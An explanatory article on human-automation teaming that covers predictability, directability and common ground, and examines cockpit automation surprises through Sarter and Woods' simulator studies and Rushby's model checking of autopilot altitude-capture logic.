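# Predictability and directability in human-automation teaming

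## What working together requires of people and machines

Human-automation teaming is the study and design of work that people and machines do together. It belongs to human factors, the discipline that fits equipment and tasks to the people who use them. Most of its classic cases come from airline cockpits, and later ones come from operating theatres, robots and AI agents. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design rules from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system accomplishing on its own a function that a human formerly carried out. The people nearby need the device to do that function correctly, but they also have to plan their own work around it and sometimes get it to do something else. The field's two main requirements for a machine are therefore predictability, which lets people plan around it, and directability, which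 lets them change what it does.

In much automated work, the person has become a supervisor who sets a goal, watches the machine act to reach it, and steps in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. A pilot does this when she types a route into the flight computer and then monitors the aircraft. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes the modern flight deck this way, with the automation handling the aircraft and the crew supervising the automation. Because the machine sits between the supervisor and the work, she gets much of her information about the work from the machine's displays and has to use its controls for much of what she can do.

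### Why dividing up the tasks was not enough

Researchers first treated teamwork between people and machines as a question of how to divide the work. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a comparison of what people and machines each do well, and designers turned it into a procedure for listing functions and assigning each to whichever would do it better. This procedure is called *function allocation*. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts its informal name, MABA-MABA, from "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

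A hospital might buy a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards in place of porters. The robot does not tire, and people are better at judging which delivery is urgent, so the list assigns the carrying to the robot and the priorities to the staff. That division seems sensible, but it doesn't specify how a nurse finds out that the robot has stopped behind a bed, how the pharmacist knows whether there is time to add one more item, or who may send the robot elsewhere when a patient changes wards.

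The underlying assumption, which researchers call the substitution myth, is that a machine can take a person's place in a task without changing the rest of the work. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that a designer who automates a subtask redistributes work and creates new dependencies. Besides carrying boxes, the porter may have told the pharmacist that a ward was short-staffed, or noticed a wrong bed number on a label. Nobody allocated these functions because they were not on any list. The nurse also takes on work that the porter never gave her, such as unlocking the robot's drawer, looking for the robot when it is late and learning where it tends to stop.

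Bradshaw and colleagues reprint a table from a 1997 review that compares the expected benefits of automation with what people experienced in practice. Designers expected automation to free people from work, but it created new mental work, often at the worst moments. Operators needed different knowledge, when designers had expected them to need less, and the old feedback was no longer enough. Even when a machine makes a task more efficient, people tend to use the gain to do more work faster, so their workload does not fall to match. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) compares working with automation to washing dishes with a five-year-old's help. The adult scrubs less but supervises more, and is not obviously better off.

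Automation can still be worthwhile despite these problems. Woods and Sarter begin by acknowledging that cockpit technology brought economic and safety gains, and Bradshaw and colleagues accept that designers can reasonably aim to use as few people as possible in some factory jobs. Designers can use the table to see where problems might arise, but not to estimate how much of the hoped-for benefit will be lost.

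Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, concluded that refining the lists of what people and machines each do better would not help, because counting who does what cannot capture changes in how people work. They proposed asking instead, "How do we make them get along together?" People kept using the lists, probably because they are simple and a project manager can fill one in. More than twenty years later, *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) still argued that allocation methods should move beyond "who does what" and account for cooperation and trust.

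### Four requirements for joint activity

In *Using Language* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark described conversation as something two people do together, with each continually checking that the other has followed. Klein and colleagues applied his account to relay races, road traffic and high-school football coaching, and then to automation. They used the term "joint activity" for an extended series of actions in which what each party does depends on what the others do. This definition excludes two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms, and two writers who each write half a paper and then staple the halves together.

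The chapter names three requirements, which rest on a foundation called the Basic Compact. In a shorter article later in 2004, the same group, joined by Robert Hoffman, counted the compact as a requirement too, making four. One of the chapter's examples, which goes back to work by Cohen and Levesque in 1991, shows all of them. Alice and Bob leave a party in separate cars, and Bob follows Alice because she knows the way home and he does not.

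The *Basic Compact* is the parties' agreement, often tacit, to work together and put up with the inconvenience. In a convoy, for example, Alice drives more slowly than she would like and passes up a complicated short cut. Either driver may leave the convoy, but must tell the other. The parties keep renewing the compact, and under it they must repair misunderstandings when they notice them.

*Mutual predictability* means that each partner can foresee the other's actions, and how long they will take, well enough to plan around them. If Alice suddenly turns down several side streets, Bob may conclude that she is lost and give up on her, even though she knows where she is going.

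*Mutual directability* means that each partner can deliberately change what the other is doing as conditions and priorities change. If Bob flashes his headlights because he needs petrol, Alice pulls over. Klein and colleagues took this requirement from Christoffersen and Woods (2002). *How to make automated systems team players* had named two properties that designers must build into automated agents from the beginning. Observability lets users see what the agents are doing and will do next, and directability lets users redirect them fluently when they see a need to intervene.

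Woods and Sarter explained in 1998 why a machine must be directable as well as predictable. A person who can see a machine's reasoning but cannot influence it may know what is wrong with its solution, yet can correct it only by taking over by hand. Taking over is a poor remedy because it gives her the whole problem while the situation is deteriorating and removes the machine's help. She needs intermediate ways to steer, sometimes a detailed instruction about one part of the problem and sometimes only a general correction. Klein and colleagues suggest *policies* as one such means. These are rules that people can change during operation and that software outside the agent enforces, so that a faulty agent cannot bypass them.

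*Common ground*, the last requirement, is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and use to interpret each other. They bring some of it with them, gain some from what has happened so far, and get some from the current state of the work. Common ground lets a relay runner shout "stick" instead of telling a teammate where to put their hand. It erodes constantly because each party sees different things and interprets them differently.

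Klein and colleagues describe a failure of teamwork that they found repeatedly in the incidents they studied. One person assumes that a colleague knows something, but the colleague doesn't know it or realize that he should, so he never asks. The first person takes his silence as confirmation. In a simulator exercise, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing, and the crew suspected a bad gauge. A real leak would make the aircraft handle unevenly, so the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He answered honestly that he was not. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was managing to hold it level and assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

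The 2004 article turns the requirements into ten challenges for designers of automated agents. They sort roughly as follows, though several would fit in two places:

- Basic Compact: an agent must take on the obligations of the compact, including notice when it can no longer do its part (challenge 1), and all parties must help to hold down the cost of coordinating (10).
- Predictability: agents must be predictable and able to predict others (3), make their status and intentions obvious (5), and interpret the signals that others give (6).
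- Directability: agents must accept direction (4), take part in negotiating goals (7), and plan in a way that leaves room for people to revise the plan midway (8).
- Common ground: agents need adequate models of what the other participants intend and how they are getting on (2), and must help to direct attention to what matters without burying people in messages (9).

How far should one trust a framework drawn from conversations and relay races? Its originators are fairly candid. They warn that any single analogy misleads, and that conversation in particular is a poor guide to work under a leader or to precisely timed plans. They also wrote in 2004 that no automation then existing or on the horizon could enter fully into a Basic Compact, and that future agents might at best take part as a young child does, literal-minded and deaf to nuance. (Whether "teammate" is the right word for such a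 machine has been in dispute ever since.)

That forecast has held up only in part. In one of their examples, a navigation service could offer the fastest route or the shortest, but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller already knows. An assistant built on a present-day language model can ask the traveller and make a fair attempt, so literal-mindedness is no longer the main obstacle. But the compact also requires a party to give notice when it drops part of the job, and an agent that converses fluently can still fail to do that. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the need for collaborative skill grows as the technology becomes more intelligent, which seems right to the extent that people give more capable systems longer and more consequential work.

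### Six terms in a hospital corridor

Writers on the subject use a handful of words that sound alike and vary independently. The delivery robot helps to separate them.

For a hospital delivery robot, *predictability* is how well others can foresee its actions and plan around them. A nurse who knows that the robot leaves the pharmacy on the hour and keeps to the left can roll a bed out at ten past without checking for it. *Reliability* is the share of cases in which the robot does its task correctly, say 98 deliveries in 100. A robot that jams at the same fire door every time is predictable but unreliable there, while one that always arrives, but by a route nobody can guess, is reliable but hard for anyone moving beds to plan around.

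*Observability* is how well others can see the robot's status and what it has registered about the team, the task and its surroundings. A display might show that the battery is low and that the sensors have picked up the bed ahead. Woods and Sarter distinguish observability from the mere availability of data. If every sensor reading is stored in a log on a hospital server, the data are available, but people in the corridor learn nothing from them. For Woods and Sarter, observability concerns the mental work a person must do to get meaning from the data. Their critical test is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for.

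*Directability* is how much others can change the robot's behaviour during the work. The robot is directable if a nurse can, for example, send it to another ward first or hold it at the door for a minute. An emergency stop alone provides very little directability, even if the robot has a good display.

*Legibility* is how quickly an observer can infer the robot's goal from its actions. If the robot swings early and wide toward the left-hand corridor, a visitor who has never seen it before can tell where it is heading. If it stays in the middle of the floor and turns at the last moment, the visitor cannot tell, but a nurse who knows the timetable still can. Predictability, by contrast, lets an observer use what she already knows about the robot to anticipate its next move.

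*Transparency* is design that shows the operator what the machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. A screen might read "Waiting for bed to clear, will go round in 20 seconds". Designers use transparency with the aim of improving observability and predictability, but this can fail if the screen faces the wall or the nurse has no time to read it.

### Next action, failure conditions, error rate

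The word "predictable" is ambiguous, because an operator may be able to predict at least three things: the machine's next action, the conditions under which it fails, and its average error rate.

Staff can check a robot's work more efficiently if they know when it fails as well as how often. Suppose the robot makes 200 deliveries a week and takes 4 to the wrong ward, all during the 10 trips when a bed outside the lift forces a detour. Staff who know only the 2 per cent error rate can decide whether the robot is worth having, but if a wrong delivery would be dangerous, they must check all 200 because any of them might be wrong. Staff who know that the errors happen only on detours can check those 10 trips and catch all 4. They know the *error boundary*, the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A nurse who can foresee only the robot's next action, such as a left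 turn, can keep out of its way but can't tell from this whether the turn is correct.

A machine can do well on one of these and badly on another. The clearest case in Klein and colleagues' chapter comes from a simulator study that Sarter and Woods published in 2000. A pilot programs an approach to one runway, including altitude limits along the way. Air traffic control then switches the flight to the parallel runway. When the pilot enters the change, the flight computer always deletes all the altitude limits, although they still apply. An engineer who knows this rule can easily predict the deletion. But a human colleague would have kept the limits in force, and the only sign of the deletion was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Only 2 of the 18 experienced pilots flew the descent as cleared. Four never noticed or understood what had happened, and the other 12 did but could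 not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

The scenario contained a known trap, so those figures do not measure how often crews fall into it on ordinary flights. They do show that following a fixed rule is not enough to make a machine predictable. Predictability also depends on who is predicting, what they know, and what displays they have.

Automation is harder to predict when the rule it follows depends on conditions that the operator may not be tracking. *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics*, a 2001 paper, contrasts automation that responds to a specific request in a deterministic way with automation that changes modes in response to the operator, the surroundings and other automated components. (A mode is a setting that determines how automation responds to inputs and which targets it pursues.) An operator may know that such a system has a low error rate and still be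 unable to predict its next action. The operator may also be unable to tell in advance which cases it will get wrong. For example, a user who knows that a software agent completes 95 per cent of a class of tasks can't tell from that figure whether it will complete a particular request.

### What adaptation and coordination cost

Klein and colleagues warned in their 2004 article that making agents more adaptable may also make them less predictable. If the delivery robot learns each nurse's habits and changes its route to suit whoever is on duty, the colleague who takes over at eight o'clock will find its behavior unfamiliar. They added that people may respond by adapting less themselves. An operator fits her habits to a machine because its behavior stays the same, and she has less reason to do so if the machine keeps adjusting to her. Klein and colleagues offered this as an argument, not an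 experimental result; researchers have since tested it by varying whether the person or the machine decides who does what.

Coordination also takes time and effort, even between people who do it well. Klein and colleagues give four reasons: parties wait for one another to finish, they spend effort handing work over, some follow the old plan until they hear it has changed, and the number of parts involved makes the cause of a failure harder to find. A relay team that stationed 24 fresh runners around a 400-metre track would lose, because every handover takes time. A robot that asked a nurse to confirm each turn would be highly directable, but it would interrupt the nurse so often that the ward would soon go back to using porters.

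Too little coordination is also risky. Parties who skimp on signals are more likely to lose common ground, after which every exchange needs more explanation. Klein and colleagues treat coordination as a continuing investment, and they want agents to take on more of the effort by conforming to people's needs instead of making people conform to theirs. This is in tension with their warning about adaptation, because an agent that conforms to each person's needs changes its behaviour from one person to the next. They do not say how much of this variation a team can absorb before its members can no longer plan around the agent.

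## How cockpit automation comes to surprise its pilots

An airliner's automation follows fixed rules and does not adapt to its pilots. Yet the researcher Earl Wiener reported in 1989 that crews in highly automated cockpits kept asking what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next. An *automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected.

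### How pilots instruct the automation

Three connected systems do most of the automatic flying. The *flight management system* stores the route and calculates the path the aircraft should follow. The *autopilot* steers the aircraft and makes it climb or descend. The *autothrottle* moves the thrust levers, which set engine power. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain how these systems fit together in the Boeing 737-300, an early "glass cockpit" airliner, in which screens replaced many of the dials.

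Pilots enter *targets*, the values the automation is set to reach or hold, in two places. They can type a whole route with its altitudes and speeds into a keyboard unit, which the automation then follows without further input. They can also use the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons, to dial in a single target such as a heading or an altitude and select the mode that will fly to it.

The mode matters because the automation can reach the same target in different ways. Suppose a pilot wants to climb to 9,000 feet. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a chosen rate, such as 2,000 feet per minute, and its airspeed may drift. In level change mode, the automation holds the airspeed and lets the climb rate vary. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways of changing altitude on this aircraft, each with its own targets and its own conditions for ending.

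Pilots find out which modes are in use by reading the *flight mode annunciations*, short codes on the display in front of each of them. Separate codes cover the autothrottle, the aircraft's vertical path and its horizontal path. They also distinguish an active mode, which is controlling the aircraft now, from an armed one, which will take over when some condition is met.

Pilots can change the automation's mode by pressing a button, but the automation can also change modes on its own. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the automation switches from climbing to holding that altitude. It also switches modes to protect the aircraft. For example, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode and the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the automation changes to level change mode, and the climb rate may change sharply without further input from the pilots.

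Settings in one place can also override settings in the other. A pilot may type in a valid descent, but the aircraft will not begin it unless someone has also dialled a lower altitude on the panel. Otherwise it stays at cruising altitude past the point where it should have descended, and slows down.

*Mode awareness* means knowing which mode is active, how the system will behave in it, and which mode will come next. Psychologists had earlier studied mode errors in devices such as word processors, in which a user does something that is right for one mode while the device is in another. Those devices changed only in response to the user, so doing nothing was fairly safe. Sarter and Woods argued that cockpit automation added a different kind of error, in which the pilot fails to step in after the automation changes mode on its own.

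### How a surprise develops

The events that lead to a surprise usually begin well before anyone is surprised. The takeoff roll of the 737-300 provides a short example.

The pilot starts the takeoff by pushing the thrust levers partway forward and pressing a button. The autothrottle then moves the levers the rest of the way to takeoff thrust, and the annunciation reads N1, the engine speed that the autothrottle targets. If the pilot pulls the levers back during this phase, the autothrottle pushes them forward again. At 64 knots the annunciation changes to THR HOLD (throttle hold), and the autothrottle stops moving the levers, which then stay where the pilot puts them.

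Now suppose that a pilot sees a warning at 40 knots and decides to stop.

1. **A mode is already active.** The pilot selected it a few seconds earlier, for a good reason.
2. **The feedback is weak.** The code N1 shows that the autothrottle controls the levers, but a pilot dealing with a warning has little reason to read it.
3. **The pilot has the wrong expectation.** She assumes that levers pulled back to idle will stay there.
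4. **The aircraft does something else.** She closes the levers and turns to braking, and the autothrottle begins to push them towards takeoff thrust.
5. **She finds out late.** She feels the levers move or notices that the aircraft is not slowing properly, and has to work out the cause while using up runway.

Pulling the levers back is enough to keep the power off at 70 knots, but at 40 knots the pilot must disconnect the autothrottle to abort safely. The effect of pulling the levers back changes at 64 knots, a speed that has no other obvious importance to a pilot trying to stop.

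The wrong expectation in step 3 comes from the pilot's *mental model*, the understanding she uses to explain and predict the system's behavior. Her model may lack the 64-knot rule. Or she may know the rule but fail to think of it in time, which psychologists call *inert knowledge*.

In this example the sequence takes seconds. With a typed-in route, it can take much longer. A pilot may enter a slower cruising speed on one page of the flight management system without realising that the descent page still holds the original, higher speed. Nothing looks wrong until the aircraft starts its descent, perhaps an hour later, and speeds up when she expected it to slow.

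### Twenty pilots between Los Angeles and San Francisco

Sarter and Woods ran an experiment to test how well pilots understood these modes, which they described in the 1993 report and published in a journal in 1994. They had already collected airline pilots' accounts of surprises and watched crews in training, and they built the troublesome situations from this work into one simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco.

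Twenty airline pilots each flew the 60-minute scenario in a 737-300 trainer that had working instruments but did not move. Fourteen were experienced on the type and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for it and had no glass-cockpit hours. An instructor in the second seat played both the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind them, recorded what the pilot did and introduced the failures. Some of the probes were events in the simulation, and others were questions that the researchers asked at quiet moments so that they did not have to stop the flight.

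Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine work such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse when the researchers asked them, just before takeoff, how to abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Sixteen described a procedure that left out disconnecting it. When asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the 16 recognised the omission, and two more were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. Of the four pilots who had included the step from the start, one thought it was standard procedure but could not say what it was for.

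The pilots were answering a question, and none of them actually ran off a simulated runway. Two of them argued that a pilot with a hand on the levers might notice them moving and push back. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not understand the autothrottle would be ready to do so. The one pilot who knew the step only as a procedure gave the right answer without a correct mental model. That pilot would probably have been safe in this case, but had no basis for working out what to do in a slightly different one.

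The researchers also asked which annunciations the pilots expected to see during the takeoff roll. Five pilots named both N1 and THR HOLD. Nine named only N1, three named only THR HOLD, and three could not predict either. This matters for step 2 of the sequence above because a pilot who does not know that a code should appear is unlikely to notice when it is missing or late.

The next probe concerned approach mode, in which the automation follows two radio beams down to the runway. The localizer guides the aircraft left and right, and the glideslope guides it up and down. For most of the flight, a pilot can leave one mode by selecting another, but this no longer works once the aircraft has captured both beams. The pilot then has to press the takeoff/go-around buttons, retune a navigation radio, or switch off the autopilot and both flight directors, which display steering guidance. The pilot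 may need to do this quickly if air traffic control orders a turn to avoid another aircraft.

Three of the 20 pilots could name all three methods, and seven could name none. Several suggested actions that would have had no effect:

- pressing the approach button again (six pilots)
- selecting another vertical mode (five)
- switching off only the autopilot or only the flight directors (five)
- selecting another horizontal mode (four)

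The number of pilots who proposed at least one ineffective method is seven in the report's results but 14 in its discussion. The higher figure may include pilots who knew no working method, but the report does not explain the difference. Either way, at least a third of the group might have spent time pressing buttons that did nothing.

Later in the approach, the observer made the glideslope signal fail at about 3,000 feet. On the real aircraft, this failure removes the glideslope indicator and the steering bars from the main attitude display, while the aircraft carries on down at its current rate. A warning flag appears only on a small standby instrument. Sarter and Woods did not time the pilots' reactions, but they saw some take several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. When the researchers asked what the failure would do, 54 per cent answered correctly.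 Only 15 per cent knew that it has different effects below 1,500 feet, where both autopilots disconnect. (These percentages cannot come from all 20 pilots. They would fit a group of 13.)

Experience helped with some tasks:

| What happened | Experienced pilots (of 14) | Pilots in training (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Had trouble using the route-following mode to join a line leading away from a radio beacon | 7 | 6 |
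| Could not say what follows from too steep a climb in vertical speed mode | 5 | 6 |
| Could not describe how to program a descent partway, to avoid traffic | 0 | 5 |
| Entered a target but forgot to activate a mode for it | 2 | 5 |
| Selected approach mode without first lowering the altitude on the panel | 5 | 3 |

The fourth row shows how people carry habits from working with each other over to automation. Someone who tells a human co-pilot "nine thousand feet" doesn't need to add an instruction to fly there. Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots who typed in a target and waited were treating the automation the same way.

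Experienced pilots also did more to fit their choice of mode to the situation. To join the line from the beacon soon after takeoff, 13 of the 14 used the panel, which is quick and lets the pilot keep looking up. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, when they had plenty of time, 11 of them reprogrammed the computer. Most of the pilots in training made the opposite choice in both cases.

But Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the groups on the aborted takeoff, leaving approach mode or the lost glideslope. A thousand hours of airline flying includes a lot of routing and descending but hardly any aborted takeoffs. Pilots could also be unaware of what they had not learned. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

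One group had 14 pilots and the other had six, so only large differences between them would have stood out. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers chose the probes because earlier pilots had trouble with them. The results are therefore better evidence of which gaps exist among qualified pilots than of how often those gaps cause trouble.

### More autonomous aircraft and the pilots' gaze

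The Airbus A-320 had more autonomous automation than the 737-300. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) used a full-mission simulation to test whether this changed the problems pilots had with automation. This was the experiment in which only 2 of 18 pilots kept to their altitude limits after a change of runway. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. The A-320's design also seemed to create more opportunities for pilots to step in late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the automation's parts acted more independently of the crew and affected each other more. They did not test the same pilots on the same events in both aircraft, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

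Neither experiment measured where pilots were looking, but a third, on the Boeing 747-400, did. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described its design when the analysis was just beginning. Mumaw worked on human factors at Boeing, and his collaborators included Sarter and the psychologist Christopher Wickens. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that recorded their eye movements. The researchers made late changes to the runway, altitude and speed. They also introduced false annunciations, changing the displayed code twice for the vertical mode and once for the autothrottle so that it no longer matched what the automation was doing. After the flight, the pilots took a test of their mental models.

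The team reported in 2007 that pilots watched basic flight values such as airspeed and altitude far more than the annunciations. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had become active, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at an annunciation but did not take in what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

That last finding limits what eye tracking can establish. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite the 2007 study as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness or understanding of it. They add that an operator may be aware of information without looking at it directly. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as what the pilot says or how the pilot uses the controls. The 747 study combined eye tracking with some of this evidence, from the pilots'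 actions and the test afterwards.

It would be easy to conclude that pilots should simply look at the annunciations more. But they have many other things to look at, and the modes stay the same for long periods, so constant checking would be wasteful. An efficient pilot looks when a change is due, and to do that she has to know when changes are due. Mumaw called this knowledge-driven monitoring. A gap in the mental model can therefore cause a gap in monitoring, and the missed annunciation was the very thing that might have corrected the model. (Pilots may also check less because the automation usually works, which is a separate cause.)

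### Modelling the machine and the pilot together

Experiments can cover only the situations that someone thought to include. In the late 1990s several researchers began looking for surprises by analysis instead, describing both the automation and the pilot's mental model as *state machines*. A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and which events move it from one to another. If the two descriptions start in agreement but some sequence of events makes them disagree, a pilot with that mental model could be surprised at that point.

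Nobody can directly observe a pilot's mental model and write it down as a state machine. Denis Javaux and Peter Polson offered a partial solution, proposing that mental models lose detail in a fairly regular way, keeping the common cases and dropping the rare ones. A modeller can therefore start with the full rules and remove those that pilots seldom encounter. The 64-knot rule is a good candidate for removal, since pilots rarely pull the levers back at that stage of a takeoff.

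In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) applied the approach to an event that Palmer had reported in 1995 from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. The event involved altitude capture, the process by which the MD-88 airliner's autopilot levels the aircraft off at a chosen altitude. The pilot arms capture during the climb, and when the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot enters a capture mode that eases it into level flight.

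The crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the altitude capture, and began climbing at about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet he pressed a button that changed the way the aircraft climbed, and the capture stayed armed. Three seconds later the autopilot entered capture mode. A tenth of a second later, he turned a wheel to raise the climb rate to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft climbed straight through 5,000 feet. "Oops, it didn't arm," he said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet after he intervened.

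It had in fact armed. The two diagrams below simplify those of Rushby and colleagues and leave out the buttons for disarming the capture and for holding the present altitude. "New climb setting" stands for any change to the aircraft's climb rate or the speed it holds.

```
PILOT'S MODEL

             arm                 arrive
NO CAPTURE -------> CAPTURE ON ----------> ALTITUDE HOLD
                    (new climb
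                     setting:
                     no change)

AUTOPILOT

             arm            near               arrive
NO CAPTURE -------> ARMED --------> CAPTURING --------> ALTITUDE HOLD
    ^               (new climb          |
    |                setting:           |
    |                no change)         |
    |                                   |
    +-------- new climb setting --------+
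```

The pilot's model is a sensible one. One control sets how the aircraft climbs and another sets where it stops. The autopilot has an extra state, and entering it disarms the capture that the pilot set. This does no harm as long as the pilot leaves the controls alone, because the autopilot is already levelling off. A new climb setting, however, takes the autopilot out of the capturing state and leaves it with no altitude at which to stop. Here is the captain's climb in both models:

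| Event | Pilot's model | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Captain arms the capture | Capture on | Armed |
| Captain changes the climb setting | Capture on | Armed |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Capture on | Capturing |
| Captain changes the climb setting again | Capture on, will stop at 5,000 feet | No capture, will keep climbing |

The models diverge at the second change of climb setting. The captain had made a similar change three seconds earlier with no ill effect, so his latest experience supported the wrong model. The annunciations showed the switch to capture mode, but nobody can read a display and reconsider in a tenth of a second.

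An extra state does not have to cause a surprise. A mental model is supposed to leave out details that make no difference to the user, and a pilot could happily treat "armed" and "capturing" as one condition if both responded alike. The test is whether the simplified model still predicts the result of every action. In Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, that test becomes a condition that must hold after every event:

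*capture is on in the pilot's model if, and only if, the autopilot is either armed or capturing.*

Rushby then used a *model checker*, a program that tries every possible sequence of events and reports any that breaks the condition. It found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

The checker was more useful for testing repairs. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude and was holding it. When Rushby tried this, the checker found that pressing the altitude-hold button early would now cancel the capture, although the pilot's model still showed it as on. He undid that part of the change, and the checker found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time during the level-off would believe the capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would continue to fly it. After a third change, the two models agreed in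 every state the system could reach.

Rushby also added a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the capture is on. This produced many mismatches, but they stopped mattering once he added a light showing that the capture was armed and assumed the pilot checked it before each action.

Rushby wrote that he did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot, so the repairs demonstrate the method and should not be read as advice to the manufacturer. The method also models very little of a pilot. A pilot may have the right mental model but fail to recall it or be too busy to use it, and the checker cannot detect either problem. It can find a possible surprise but does not estimate how often one will occur.

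### A case that no mental model can cover

A second altitude-capture case, from a different and widely used autopilot, is harder to blame on the pilot's knowledge. *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* (2000), by Asaf Degani of NASA and the computer scientist Michael Heymann, starts from a 1989 incident. An aircraft was at 26,500 feet and levelling off for 27,000 when a controller told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing gently. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet.

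Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, works through the same autopilot with other numbers. The aircraft is climbing towards 27,000 feet and enters capture mode at 25,000. As it passes 26,000, the pilot dials in a new altitude:

| New altitude (feet) | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 | Climbs and levels off there |
| 26,500 | Climbs and levels off there |
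| 25,500 | Turns back down and levels off there |
| 24,500 | Climbs without limit |

A pilot who had seen the first three results would reasonably conclude that in capture mode the aircraft always goes to the altitude on the dial, but the fourth result contradicts this. The training manual implied a different rule, that the aircraft will climb without limit if the new altitude is below its current one. This rule correctly predicts the fourth result but not the third.

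Whether the autopilot goes to a new altitude actually depends on the altitude at which capture mode began. In a climb, it goes to any new altitude above that point and ignores any below it. That point varies with the climb, and no display shows it. A pilot could find it by watching for the annunciation to change and reading the altimeter at that moment, but Rushby considered this feasible only in theory.

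Suppose two aircraft with identical displays are both passing 26,000 feet in capture mode, and both pilots dial in 25,500. The aircraft that entered capture mode at 25,000 feet will descend, while the one that entered at 25,700 will keep climbing. Any mental model that relies on the displays must lead both pilots to the same prediction, which will be wrong for one of them. Rushby concluded that pilots could not form an accurate model from the information available, and called the design flawed.

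### How far better training could close the gap

Degani and Heymann reasonably separate two questions, whether the pilot's model is adequate for the task and whether the interface is. Training can repair the model, but if the interface lacks a value the pilot needs, a better-trained pilot will know what is missing and still be unable to predict what the automation will do.

On this test, the aborted takeoff looks like a case for training. The N1 and THR HOLD annunciations show whether the aircraft has passed 64 knots, and a pilot who knows the 64-knot rule can act on that. Approach mode is less clear. A pilot can learn the three ways out of it, but has to remember them under pressure because the display doesn't list them. When the glideslope was lost, many pilots did not know what effect the failure would have, which better training could address. Some also took minutes to notice that a symbol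 had disappeared, and Sarter and Woods blamed this on a design that signals a fault by removing something from the display. In the second altitude-capture case, training alone cannot solve the problem.

Mumaw reported that training at the time covered how to carry out procedures but rarely when to use a mode or why it behaved as it did, and that airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job. This was hard to do in the cockpit, where pilots usually had no teacher. They also got little feedback about the automation's state, so they could get a good result for the wrong reason and never find out. Sarter and Woods had made a similar point about the pilots they studied, who could avoid what they did not understand by sticking to a few familiar methods. Sarter and Woods wanted airlines to keep training pilots after qualification, using simulated situations that required them to apply their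 knowledge rather than just recite it.

More than two decades after the 737 experiment, pilots still had trouble explaining automation surprises. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots, 178 of whom gave usable answers, written descriptions of odd behaviour by automation that was working properly. In one scenario, the aircraft began an altitude capture, the pilot dialled in an altitude it had already passed, and the aircraft kept climbing. Of the 89 pilots who received this question, 49 per cent gave only acceptable explanations and 42 per cent gave no acceptable explanation. Across the scenarios, the share giving only acceptable explanations ranged from 21 per cent, for a programmed descent that missed its altitude limits, to 83 per cent, for an aircraft that turned too late to line up with the runway.

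Flying hours, rank, experience with automation and the source of a pilot's training did not predict these scores. Like the 737 experiment, this suggests that experience alone does not fill the gaps. It is weaker evidence about training, because the researchers compared where pilots said they had learned about automation and did not test a better course against an ordinary one. Some pilots also answered questions about aircraft they did not fly. The capture question was easier than the real problem, since the new altitude lay below the point where capture began. We therefore cannot tell from the answers whether pilots would have predicted the opposite result for an altitude just above that point.

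Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches them or fails to. For the takeoff, a pilot would learn that the autothrottle controls the levers, uses airspeed, targets takeoff thrust, and releases the levers at 64 knots. This is a modest amount to learn for one mode, but there is more to learn when an aircraft has dozens of modes that affect one another.

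Researchers disagree about how much of this complexity is necessary. Mauro and colleagues argue that designers cannot make the automation much simpler, because it has to operate in a complex and changing environment. Sarter and Woods thought designers should reduce the number and complexity of modes where they could, though they accepted that customers and varied flying conditions created pressure for more. The altitude-capture rule counts against Mauro and colleagues' argument, at least as a general defence of complexity. Under that rule, the result of turning a dial depends on where the aircraft was when a mode began. Neither weather nor air traffic requires this, and Rushby proposed a simpler rule that always sent the aircraft to the altitude on the dial.

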